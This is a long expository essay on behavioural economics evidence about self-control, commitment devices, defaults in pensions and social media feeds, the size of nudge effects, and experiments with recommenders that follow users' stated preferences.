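### Limits that people set on their own phones

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested self-control in the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and installed an app on participants' phones that recorded screen time. A 2026 policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*, revisits the results.

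The researchers offered randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes less per day, a fall of 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using them 12 minutes less per day than the control group. This suggests that use is habit-forming, so watching clips tonight makes a user more likely to watch them next month.

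A second treatment let people set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. Although nobody paid them to, 89% did, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. The effect didn't fade, as a novelty effect would have. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they only wanted to sound virtuous.

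Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%, so a uniform cut would do little for some people and take away time that others wanted to spend.

The 31% is the gap between people's actual use and what it would be if they followed the preferences they have in advance. It measures harm only if those preferences are the right standard. The surveys provide some separate evidence on whether they are. People in the bonus group reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Reducing use therefore helped people somewhat,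 but much less than the word "addiction" might suggest. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, and stress that people can overuse a product and still get a lot from it.

The participants were volunteers, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched the use they called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the tool without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. But the estimated share rises when they reweight the sample to match the American population. The experiment also ran before short videos spread to most platforms, which may have made self-control harder.

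### A trap between people

Some people who say they wish they used an app less have no internal conflict. According to Allcott and colleagues, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that users report benefiting from social media when they consider their own use in isolation, but that the overall effect on welfare is negative once harm to non-users is included. Users who would prefer that a platform did not exist may stay on it because leaving would cut them off from everyone else.

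Suppose all of a student's friends use an app. Compared with a world where the app didn't exist, she is 1 point worse off using it and would be 4 points worse off if she alone quit (the numbers are invented). She keeps using it, and a survey of what she would lose by quitting would value the app at 3 points. Her friends may be in the same position.

On both Sunday and Monday night, she likes a world without the app best, using it with her friends second and leaving by herself least. Her earlier and later preferences don't conflict, so there is no reason to favor the earlier ones, and a lock on her phone would leave her 3 points worse off. Overuse from poor self-control is an internality, a harm that a person does to her future self. In the trap, people harm one another, so the remedy has to bind several of them together. Allcott and colleagues cite Wait Until 8th, an American pledge by parents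 not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when pupils are about fourteen. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed.

A company could tell the two problems apart by offering users limits on their use. A user with a self-control problem may accept a limit that applies only to her, while a user in a trap wants one only if her friends have it too. Most participants in the phone experiment accepted limits on themselves alone, so a trap can't fully explain why they wanted to use less. The two problems can also make each other worse, because one person's overuse makes it harder for her friends to stay away.

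### Whether the earlier choice is the true one

Many economists infer from results like these that the earlier choice is the real preference and the later one a lapse. A feed that gives extra weight to what users call their ideal preferences relies on a similar inference. The reversals aren't random carelessness, since in Amsterdam about 70 people switched one way and five the other. But a bias in the earlier choice would fit that pattern just as well as a lapse in the later one.

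People make predictable errors when they choose ahead. Read and Loewenstein (1995) found in *Diversification Bias* that people who choose several items at once for later choose more variety than people who choose each one just before consuming it. They seem to expect to tire of a favourite sooner than they do. Read and van Leeuwen cite research by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell in which people also overestimated how quickly they would tire of the same music or food. A user who asks on Sunday for five different subjects, because she expects to be bored with science by Wednesday, may be better off if the app keeps showing her science when she is still interested on Wednesday, since her later choice is better informed.

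None of these experiments varied tiredness, but the hunger results suggest that people who feel fresh will underestimate how much tiredness will change what they want. That would make the Sunday plan a poor guide to Monday night. A change in how people feel wouldn't explain all the switching, though, since people who were equally hungry both times also switched.

People planning ahead may also choose what sounds good. This objection applies especially to survey answers, but most of these studies used real choices, and the DVD customers had no researcher to impress. Even so, a real choice made in advance can require no immediate sacrifice. The office worker who orders an apple for next week gives up no chocolate today. Similarly, the promise made by the smokers in Read and van Leeuwen's comparison shows mainly that they would like their later selves to make the effort. A payment or a binding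 limit is better evidence, because the person gives up money or accepts a restriction to back up the plan.

Finally, people may change their choices because they learn something in between. Sadoff and colleagues worried that fruit might have arrived bruised in Chicago, where all the fruit and vegetables were perishable and none of the snacks were. In Los Angeles they offered a mix of perishable and non-perishable foods and still found the effect. News that is equally likely to favour either option also can't explain reversals that go mostly one way. But that argument doesn't apply to a user who finds every Monday that work has worn her out, because her tiredness always favours the clip and is a good reason to watch one.

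Keinan and Kivetz's *Repenting Hyperopia* suggests that distance from a choice does not always lead people to favour virtue, since their regret over missed pleasures grows with time. Anyone who trusts a plan made in advance because it is far from the temptation needs a reason to give less weight to a judgement made years afterwards, which is even further away.

The case for the earlier choice is therefore strongest when the person knows the options well, was in an ordinary state when she made the plan, has learned nothing since, and gave something up to keep to it. The phone limits come close to meeting these conditions, but a topic ticked once on a settings page does not.

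### Why a commitment device is not an override

A commitment device restricts a person's later choices at her request. If the user tells the app on Sunday to lock the clips on Monday night, the app follows her stated preference by locking them. If it locks them because it predicts that she will regret watching, it overrides her. The screen looks the same in both cases, but only in the first has she decided that she has a problem, chosen the remedy and kept the power to end it.

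When she asks for the clips on Monday night and the app refuses, it goes against what she says now. But she foresaw this request and told the app how to treat it, whereas in an override the company decides by itself which of her statements counts. Her instruction doesn't prove that the documentary is better for her, but it permits the app to refuse her even if the company has no theory of what is good for her.

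A user's permission means less if she doesn't understand what she is agreeing to. In an experiment with 1,248 gym users, reported in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues found high demand for contracts that penalised people for missing their exercise targets. The contracts did increase exercise, but demand partly reflected mistaken beliefs and imprecise judgements of what the contracts were worth to the people choosing them. Demand also depends heavily on the terms. Laibson's 2010 slides report that 28.4% of clients accepted a restricted savings account from a bank in the Philippines, while only 11% of smokers accepted the offer of a contract under which they would forfeit a deposit if they failed a nicotine test. A free phone limit that 89% of people set is much less risky than these commitments.

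A refusal to commit is also hard to interpret. It may come from naivety, but Ericson and Laibson point out that people can prioritize the present without being inconsistent or wanting commitment. For example, a user who watches clips every night and declines a lock may simply prefer clips.

A limit can take account of both what a user wanted when she set it and what she wants when she reaches it. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned participants to limits that they could extend at once, after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all. A short wait should be enough if temptation fades quickly, because the user then decides about viewing that is still some minutes away. If she has had a terrible day and still wants the clip after five minutes, she can watch it. The researchers are still studying how long the delay should be. Many of the limits built into phones have no delay,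 so a user can dismiss them at the moment she set them up for.

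## Experiments on defaults

The participants in the self-control experiments all made a choice. Most users of a recommender never change its settings, so the company that runs it has to decide what to infer from their inaction. Suppose an app offers a ranked feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows. It starts everyone on the ranked feed, and a year later 95% of users are still there. The best evidence on whether this means they prefer the ranked feed comes from pensions, because employers have changed what happens to workers who do nothing.

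### Workers who did nothing

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account into which a worker pays part of her wages, often with a matching sum from her employer. She has to sign up under the older opt-in system, but under automatic enrolment she starts paying in unless she objects.

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired before and after a company introduced automatic enrolment. The later group was much more likely to participate. Many of them also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few of the earlier employees had chosen. Unless the later employees had different preferences from the earlier ones, keeping the default can't have meant that they preferred it to the alternatives.

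Silence under the opt-in system was just as hard to interpret. A graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that about 25% of workers hired before automatic enrolment were participating after one month, and about 80% after twenty months. An employer who took silence in the first month as a refusal would have been wrong about many of the workers who had not yet joined.

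### Effects that shrink with time

Early studies mostly measured contributions among workers who stayed with the same employer. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) also took into account what happened when workers left, and revised some of their own earlier findings. They studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both, comparing 62,430 workers hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

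Extrapolating from the early research would imply that these policies raised saving by 2.6% of income on average, but Choi and colleagues' fullest estimate is 0.6%. Workers hired under the old rules raised their own contributions and closed much of the gap with those hired under the new rules. Many workers left before they had earned the right to keep the employer's contributions, and leavers cashed out 42% of their balances. In a wider sample of 21 plans, only 43% of workers accepted the first automatic increase and 29% the third, whereas earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%. Choi and colleagues' main sample is small, at nine companies, but they cite data on more than two million savers in which 40% of departing workers cashed out everything.

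Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in more than 100 American plans and a British survey. The gains from automatic enrolment were smaller after 36 months than after 12, though the policy still made savings much less unequal. An earlier draft, Choukhmane (2019), also followed British workers who moved from an employer that had to enrol them to one that didn't yet have to. They were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's pension than colleagues who hadn't been subject to the rule before they arrived. Being enrolled by default apparently hadn't got them into the habit of saving.

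Defaults therefore have a large effect on what people do at first and a smaller one on what they eventually do. But the effect may fade less for a feed's users than for savers. Savers stand to gain tax relief and employer contributions, and they can see the deduction on their payslips. A user who would prefer the other feed may never learn that it exists.

### Why people stay with a default

What a company can infer from users' silence depends on why they keep the default. The simplest explanation is that switching takes more effort than it is worth to them, in which case silence shows only that they don't mind the default enough to make the effort. Choukhmane estimates that changing a pension contribution costs a worker the equivalent of about $250, while earlier research put the average near $2,000. The earlier figure was higher because it treated the employer's money as lost for good when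 a worker failed to join, though she can make up much of it by contributing more later. If switching costs the equivalent of $2,000, a worker who stays silent might still badly want to change, but if it costs $250, she probably doesn't expect to lose much by waiting.

She may also mean to switch and keep putting it off. Suppose that changing feeds takes 5 units of effort, and that the better feed is worth 1 unit more on every later night. As in the example of the two videos, she gives anything after tonight only 0.6 of its weight. The effort of switching tonight therefore counts as 5 units. If she waits until tomorrow, the effort counts as only 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the night she misses on the better feed adds 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The total is 3.6, so she waits. If she makes the same comparison every night, always expecting to switch the next day, after thirty nights she has given up 30 units to avoid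 5 units of effort. In this case her silence doesn't mean she wants to keep the old feed, since she intends to switch.

Other people treat the default as advice. Madrian and Shea thought some employees did, and an experiment shows how such trust can form. Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, had 306 people choose repeatedly between three shapes, each with a price and a payoff that depended on its area. The computer preselected one shape, which was usually the best for some participants and rarely the best for others. Nobody told them which group they were in. In test rounds where the preselection was random, people followed it in proportion to how good a guide it had been so far.

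A user who stays with the default for this reason is trusting the company to know which default is right, so the company can't cite her staying as evidence that it chose correctly. Forsgren and colleagues' participants also saw after every choice what the other shapes would have paid, but a feed's users never see how their evening would have gone with the other feed. They may therefore keep trusting a bad default for much longer.

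Finally, people may judge alternatives against their starting point and weigh losses more heavily than gains. A user who started on the ranked feed would then be sincerely attached to it, but would have become attached to the other feed if she had started there. Choukhmane tested this idea, and the related one that people anchor on the number they are given, using 86 plans that raised their default contribution. Under both theories, a higher default should not drive people out of the plan, but participation fell. The effort explanation fits better, because someone who would rather save nothing may put up with a deduction of 3% of pay but find it worth the trouble to escape 6%.

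Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tested competing explanations by randomly assigning employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as matching 50% of their contributions. Further experiments pointed to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans, and under either explanation, keeping the default is not good evidence of what someone wants.

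People who switch away from a default reveal more about their preferences than people who stay, because switching takes effort. If a company randomly assigned half of its new users to start on each feed, it could learn what those who switch want. As with Goldin and Reck's method, it would still have to make an assumption about those who stay.

### How large the effects are

A default is one kind of nudge, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. But researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked, which inflates such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting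 for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with statistical models that estimate which results are missing:

| Type of nudge | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| All types | 0.43 | 0.04 |

For information and assistance, the corrected data favour an average effect of zero. For structure, they are inconclusive, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for structure rose to 0.23, and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one.

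Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the original results were positive, and that the correction assumes a symmetrical spread of true effects. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that many nudges backfired and that nobody published those results. But perhaps most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects to averaging such different interventions at all.

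DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining every trial that two American "nudge units" had run for government agencies. They analysed 126 trials covering 23 million people. These nudges increased the behaviour they promoted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. The typical academic nudge reached 484 people and the typical government one about 10,000, so the academic trials could detect only large effects. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academics published only about one in ten trials that found no significant result.

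The 1.4 points can't serve as an estimate for defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of the main analysis. The units had tried them in just one trial, since agencies could rarely change what happens to people who do nothing. Most of their nudges were letters and emails that simplified a message or reminded people to act. A letter works only if the recipient opens it, agrees with it and acts, whereas a default requires none of these steps and so affects the busy and forgetful people whom a letter misses. Some so-called defaults still require people to act. If a clinic books a patient in for a flu vaccination without asking, she still has to turn up.

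Newer estimates leave it uncertain how well defaults and other nudges work in general. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an effect of 0.58 for defaults, but based on only 14 results and with a range from 0.17 to 1.00. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a review of 14 meta-analyses in which the average effect of nudges was indistinguishable from zero after correction, and no feature reliably predicted which ones succeeded. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, found an average effect of zero for attempts to make people's behaviour greener. The average for the eleven results they classed as nudges was somewhat higher, but too uncertain to be conclusive.

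The pension studies are stronger evidence than any of these averages because they compare large groups of workers and record what the workers saved. They show that a default can change the share of people who choose an option by tens of percentage points, but not that every default will. The workers who turned down automatic increases show that people do opt out when a default requires more and more of them.

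### Choosing a default when leaving is costly

If staying with a default reveals so little about what people want, a company can't find the best default by counting who stays. It has to ask how much worse off each default would leave the people it doesn't suit. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, did this for pensions under several explanations of why people stay. The best default depended on the explanation and on which of a worker's choices an analyst treated as evidence of what was good for the worker. Still, they found fairly robust grounds for setting the default at either the highest contribution that the employer matches or zero.

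A default should do the most good when it matches what many people already want. An employer who matches retirement contributions up to 6% of pay gives workers a strong reason to save 6% and a weaker one to save 7%, so many will want to save exactly 6%. A default at that rate spares them the effort of changing it. Others want to save nothing for now, and a default of zero spares them the same effort.

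Choosing between such candidates also takes a value judgement, because the same evidence about behaviour can support different policies. In Choukhmane's model, the opt-in system is best if the policymaker is exactly as patient as the workers and gives low earners no special weight. If the policymaker is more patient than the workers, or cares more about low earners, the best default is near the top of the match.

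The same reasoning applies to the app with two feeds. Of every 100 users, 70 prefer the ranked feed and 30 prefer the feed of accounts they follow. The first group cares less. A year on the wrong feed costs each of them 4 units, but it costs each member of the second group 12. Finding and changing the setting costs anyone 5. For a given default,

total loss = (number who prefer the other feed) × (5 or their loss from staying, whichever is smaller)

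If the ranked feed is the default, the 30 switch because they lose 5 by switching and gain 12, so the total loss is 30 × 5 = 150. If the other feed is the default, the 70 stay because they would lose 5 by switching and gain only 4, so the total loss is 70 × 4 = 280. The ranked feed is the better default, even though 30 users leave it and nobody leaves the other. A company that judged defaults by how few users left would choose the worse one, because it would mistake staying for satisfaction.

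### When asking beats both defaults

The company could instead ask every new user to pick a feed before starting. Suppose that reading the question and thinking about it costs each user 2 units, and that everyone then picks the feed that suits them. Asking costs 200 in total, which is worse than the ranked default. But this assumes that users switch whenever it is worth their while. The table adds two cases in which nobody ever gets round to it:

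| Users | Loss with ranked feed as default | Loss with followed accounts as default | Loss from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30, who switch when it pays | 150 | 280 | 200 |
| 70 and 30, who never switch | 360 | 280 | 200 |
| 95 and 5, who never switch | 60 | 380 | 200 |

In the second row, the 30 users who dislike the ranked feed stay with it and lose 12 each, instead of switching and losing 5. This makes the feed of followed accounts the better default, although most users prefer the ranked feed, and asking users which they want is better than either default. In the third row, people procrastinate just as much, but nearly all of them want the same feed, so asking 100 people in order to help five isn't worth it.

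In 2009, the economist Gabriel Carroll and colleagues reached a general version of this result in a model of pension saving by people with present bias. They compared automatic enrolment with requiring every worker to choose. They found that requiring a choice is best when people tend to procrastinate and want very different things, while a default is best when most people want much the same thing.

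The case for asking also depends on what the 5 units represent. An analyst who thinks users only dread the task, which would take them ten seconds, might not count all 5 as a loss. The ranked default then looks better in the first row, because the 30 who leave it lose less by leaving. Bernheim and colleagues treat how much of the 5 to count as part of the dispute over which choices should count towards welfare, and data on who switches can't resolve it.

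Asking users works badly if they can't answer. Someone who has never seen either feed may guess, and her answer may depend on which one the company lists first. The app could let her try each for a week and then ask, which is little trouble for her and gives her the comparison she lacked. It can't sensibly do this for every setting, because if each question is a burden of 2 units, twenty would add up to 40.

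These sums exclude what the company earns. If the ranked feed keeps people watching for longer, the company has a reason to make it the default in all three rows. It can also change the sums by hiding the setting, which raises the burden of switching from 5 to 15. The 30 users would then stay on the wrong feed and lose 12 each, and the company could report that almost nobody had wanted to switch.

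### Settings that a user has changed

An app that doesn't ask new users what they want has to choose a setting for them. The default may be bad or paternalistic, but it doesn't override a user who has expressed no view. Once she changes the setting, she has stated a preference, and changing it back overrides her, whether the company does it for revenue or for her own good. The issue has already reached a Dutch court in a case about Meta's feed setting.

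To respect this difference, a company has to record who set each value as well as the value itself. Two users may both be on the feed of followed accounts, one because she chose it and the other because it was the default when she joined. If the company later makes the ranked feed the default, it should leave the first user where she is, but it can move the second without contradicting her, though it should tell her. A user who opened the settings page, read the options and left them alone is an intermediate case, and a "keep this" button would let her confirm that she wants the current setting.

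Settings can also reset accidentally, when a user buys a new phone or reinstalls the app. Similarly, a worker whose pension contributions have risen over several years starts again at the new employer's lowest default rate when she changes jobs. Choi and colleagues suggest letting her keep her old rate at the new job. A platform could likewise save feed settings to a user's account, at far less expense.

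Repeatedly resetting users to the ranked feed can make them stop switching away from it, and the company can then cite their inaction in its defence. For example, each of the 30 users who lose 12 units a year on the ranked feed would lose 5 units by switching and gain 12 if the switch lasted a year. If the app reset the feed every four months, each switch would still lose the user 5 units but gain only 4, so the user would stop switching. The company's records would show someone who tried the other feed and then settled on the ranked one.

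A choice can still become outdated. The preference behind it may have been short-lived, like those in Simon and colleagues' experiments, and a user who picked a feed three years ago may have forgotten that she did. That is a good reason to ask her again, but not to change the setting first and wait to see whether she complains. She might stay silent for any of the reasons that keep workers in pension plans they never chose.

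## Experiments with feeds built on what people say

Most users don't change a recommender's settings, so researchers can learn little from ordinary feeds about what would happen if a system followed what people say they want. They have therefore built feeds that do this and compared them with other feeds.

In *Tailoring Recommendation Algorithms to Ideal Preferences Makes Users Better Off*, Khambatta and colleagues (2023) reported an early experiment with 6,488 people. They built one recommender to match what each person actually prefers and another to match what the person would ideally prefer. The recommendations matched to ideals got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt more strongly that they were better off and had spent their time well. They were also willing to pay more for the service and thought they were more likely to use it again.

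If these results hold on a real platform, a company that followed its users' ideals would lose some clicks but might gain customers. But apart from the clicks, the results are mostly self-reports. The user who asked for more science would probably call an hour of science videos time well spent, whether or not it did her more good than the celebrity clips. And people who expect to come back to a service don't always do so.

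### Political posts on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets that Twitter's existing engagement ranking selected for users with those a newest-first feed would have shown them. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also didn't prefer the political tweets the ranking selected to those in the newest-first feed. This is a poor result for a system with so much data about its users, since a newest-first feed isn't tailored to their preferences at all. This finding applies only to political tweets, however, and users may have liked the ranking's other choices.

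Milli and colleagues then examined what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. The feed would contain less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it might favour posts that agree with the user's politics. A platform could correct for this by adding posts from the other side that users hadn't asked for. Doing this for the users' own good would be paternalistic, while doing it to improve public debate would need a different justification, based on benefits to other people.

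Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found no such narrowing. In interviews of about an hour, 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 each arranged a news feed from a set of 15 posts. Their feeds mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as a feed that ordered the same posts by original engagement, and they put more reliable sources near the top.

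The set-up made a balanced feed likely, because the researchers had chosen the 15 posts to cover both sides. Participants were also arranging the feed for an imagined person, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. The researchers hoped this would make participants worry less about looking good, but it also changed the question from what they wanted to read to what someone else ought to read. One participant included opposing views so that the imagined reader wouldn't assume their own side could do no wrong. That choice is more like the choice architects in Cologne limiting other people's options than a user making a request about her own feed.

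Most of the 20 participants found the feeds they had arranged more satisfying than the engagement feed, but they were comparing their own work with an unpersonalised ranking. Four participants arranged feeds that resembled an engagement ranking. Two of them did so on purpose, because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable.

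Kim and colleagues interviewed only people whose words and behaviour had conflicted in an earlier survey, so the study can't show how common such conflicts are. In that survey, people had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a conflict if someone engaged with a low-quality post but gave that kind of post no more than one coin. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so a person could meet this test without strongly wanting to avoid such posts.

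### Turning wishes into a ranking

A feed that follows what a user says is limited by how well her words express what she wants. Some tools help by giving users a list of terms to choose from. Kolluri and colleagues (2025) built Alexandria, a browser extension that reorders an X feed by any of 78 values, and found that users' needs varied enough to justify such a long list. This finding supports giving people detailed controls, but it doesn't show that people are better off with the feeds they make.

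*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tested whether people can tell that a feed follows their values. In the first experiment, 141 users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values and were then asked which of two unlabelled versions of their own feed better reflected a value they held strongly. They chose correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 users used sliders to set the values their feed should follow, and then recognised the resulting feed 63.4% of the time. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised their own settings in only about 27% of the comparisons, and the other correct answers were lucky guesses.

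Recognition was 72.6% for users who had changed one slider but 61.5% for those who had changed more. So a long list of controls may let people say more about what they want while making it harder for them to check the result and correct it. The experiments didn't measure whether people liked the feeds more, and someone might recognise her chosen values in a feed and still find it dull.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 Americans online for a single session of about 40 minutes. Everyone first described, in their own words, a feed they would like. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics, and the qualities they wanted in a post. The others wrote a second description using written guidance. The system built a feed from each description using real posts from the social network Bluesky, and participants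 compared their two feeds.

| Second feed came from | Preferred it to the first | No preference | Preferred the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interviews helped mostly by filling in details that people had left out. One sports fan had asked for scores, injury reports and trade rumours without saying which sports, and the first feed was mostly about soccer. After the interviewer asked, the second feed covered American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Another participant had asked for news of "my community" without saying where it was. Following the literal words served these people badly, but the system only needed to ask for the missing details, not override what they had said.

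More detail didn't always help. Some people found the interview feed repetitive. A *Star Wars* fan saw more *Star Wars* posts in the first feed, probably because the extra conditions in the second gave the main one less weight. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could encourage a user to ask for something that few posts covered.

The interviews also changed how people judged posts. People who had been interviewed rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did, even though both groups had written their first descriptions under the same conditions. The interview may have helped them notice what they already wanted, or its questions may have given them new standards, in which case the interviewer helped create the preferences that the second feed then satisfied. Popowski and colleagues compared only feeds built from words, so their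 results show how to collect stated preferences, but not whether a feed should follow them instead of behaviour.

### Keeping a feed in line with changing wishes

Even a good description of what a user wants goes out of date. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension that lets users update their wishes as they watch YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users write wishes such as "see more scientific fun facts" or "avoid video games". While they scroll, the extension prompts them to say whether a video fits a wish, suggests new wishes and summarises what they have been watching.

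Compass then hides or inserts videos in the feed directly. It also searches for suitable videos in a background tab, plays them and likes them, and YouTube's recommender treats this activity as the user's own behaviour. This turns a stated preference into the kind of evidence the recommender already uses, so the user does not have to train the feed herself by refusing clips one at a time.

In a field study, 15 people used the extension for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had the full version. The other seven had a version without prompts and had to write their wishes on a separate page and press a button to apply them again. Videos that matched what users had asked to see made up 49.3% of the feed with the full version and 20.3% with the other.

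The prompts did lead people to say more. Users of the full version revised their wishes 11.5 times on average, while the other group made one revision in total, and one person forgot the tool existed. But reflection doesn't seem to explain most of the difference in what people saw, which Barua and colleagues attribute largely to the background activity. This ran about 21 times per person in the full version and 6 times in the other. The difference was also largest at the start and then narrowed, whereas an effect of repeated reflection should have grown. Both groups had a version of the tool, so the study doesn't show how either feed compared with ordinary YouTube.

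The viewing times are better evidence of whether people mean what they say. With the full version, the videos people had asked for took up 58.7% of viewing time, more than their share of the feed, so people weren't asking for videos and then skipping them. However, their requests included Beatles history and Champions League football, which take little self-control to watch. The result might have been different if they had asked for three-hour documentaries.

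### When people's own criteria do worst

The experiments so far concern news and entertainment. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) tested recommendations on people looking for work and found that following stated preferences was the worst option. They ran two experiments with the French public employment service, one in March 2022 with 18,947 job seekers and another in June 2023 with 30,973. Each person opened one emailed list of ten vacancies selected by a randomly assigned algorithm.

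One algorithm ranked vacancies by how well they matched each person's profile and the criteria they gave when registering, such as occupation, pay and travelling distance. Another used past hires to predict which jobs people were likely to get. On average, the second algorithm's top vacancy came 2,027th in the first algorithm's ranking.

In the first experiment, the ranking by declared criteria got the fewest clicks (4.2% of vacancies) and the fewest applications (0.45%). It also got the lowest ratings when job seekers scored the first two vacancies on their list out of ten. A mixed ranking, which discarded the half of the vacancies with the worst hiring prospects and ordered the rest by the declared criteria, got the highest ratings.

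A rating is itself a stated preference, so the low ratings suggest that people didn't simply approve of whatever matched their earlier answers. One reason the ranking by declared criteria lost may be that the job seekers chose the criteria but the employment service chose their weights. Occupation and skills together accounted for two thirds of the score and pay for less than 7%. The criteria also left out the chance of getting the job. An application to a typical vacancy in this ranking had about a 2% chance of success, compared with 6% in the hiring algorithm's ranking. Every job seeker cares about that chance, so taking it into account doesn't contradict what they asked for.

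Bied and colleagues also tried to measure welfare. In their model, a person applies if a job seems worth the trouble of applying and the risk of rejection. A single application shows that the job passed this test but not by how much. If people like her apply often, however, the job probably passes comfortably. With *a* as the chance that she applies and *p* as the chance that an application succeeds, the value of showing her a vacancy is proportional to

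*p* × [−log(1 − *a*)]

Suppose 30% of people like her would apply for job A, where 2% of applications succeed, and 20% would apply for job B, where 4% succeed. A ranking by predicted applications puts A first. The index gives A a score of 0.02 × 0.36 = 0.007 and B a score of 0.04 × 0.22 = 0.009, so it puts B first.

The second experiment tested an algorithm that combined declared criteria with predictions of applications and hires. It got about twice as many applications as the ranking by declared criteria, and its score on the index was close to the highest possible. An algorithm that predicted only applications did nearly as well, so in this setting following behaviour came close to maximising the researchers' measure of welfare.

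That measure is also based on behaviour, though. It relies on people knowing their chances and applying for the jobs that are best for them, so a job that attracts many applicants would score well even if it made them miserable. Hiring data would be better evidence, but the first experiment led to only three hires. The experiments also had no group without recommendations, so they compare algorithms but don't show whether any of them helped people find work.

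### Choosing an algorithm instead of describing a feed

A company could avoid interpreting users' wishes by offering several algorithms and letting users pick. Schleef (2026) tested whether people can recognise which one serves them well, in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*. In July 2024, 284 Americans repeatedly chose from lists of ten lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how well they suited the person's attitude to risk. The other also considered each lottery's cost to the platform, so it favoured lotteries the person would like but that paid out little on average. Participants had ten rounds with each algorithm and knew them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

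The second algorithm made people worse off by about $0.57 a round, after adjusting for their attitudes to risk. They did adapt by choosing the lottery at the top of the list less often, 21.3% of the time compared with 44.6% under the better algorithm.

Participants then received $1, which they could spend to improve their odds of getting the algorithm they preferred for the last ten rounds. On average they spent $0.14 in favour of the better algorithm, but the amount a person spent was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it.

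The low average doesn't mean that people undervalued good recommendations. They had a 50% chance of getting the better algorithm without paying, and guaranteeing it cost the full $1. Because only one round counted towards their pay, the guarantee was worth about half of $0.57, or $0.29, so people could expect to end up with the most money by spending nothing. It is more worrying that people who had more to gain didn't pay more. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, people choosing between two AI agents were also poor judges of which one would serve them better.

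Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers. Users of a real service could read descriptions and reviews, which the participants couldn't, but they would also have to judge recommendations much more complicated than lotteries with three prizes. People may reasonably value choosing their own algorithm even if they choose no better than chance, as Mill's second argument for leaving people alone would suggest.

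### Judging a feed by the answers that built it

In most of these experiments, the evidence that a feed was good was of the same kind as the evidence that had built it:

| Study | What the favoured feed used | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Khambatta and colleagues | People's ideal preferences | Mostly by people's answers about the service |
| Popowski and colleagues | People's descriptions of a feed | By the same people's ratings minutes later |
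| Kim and colleagues | Participants' own arrangement of posts | By the same participants' opinions, and by ratings of the sources |
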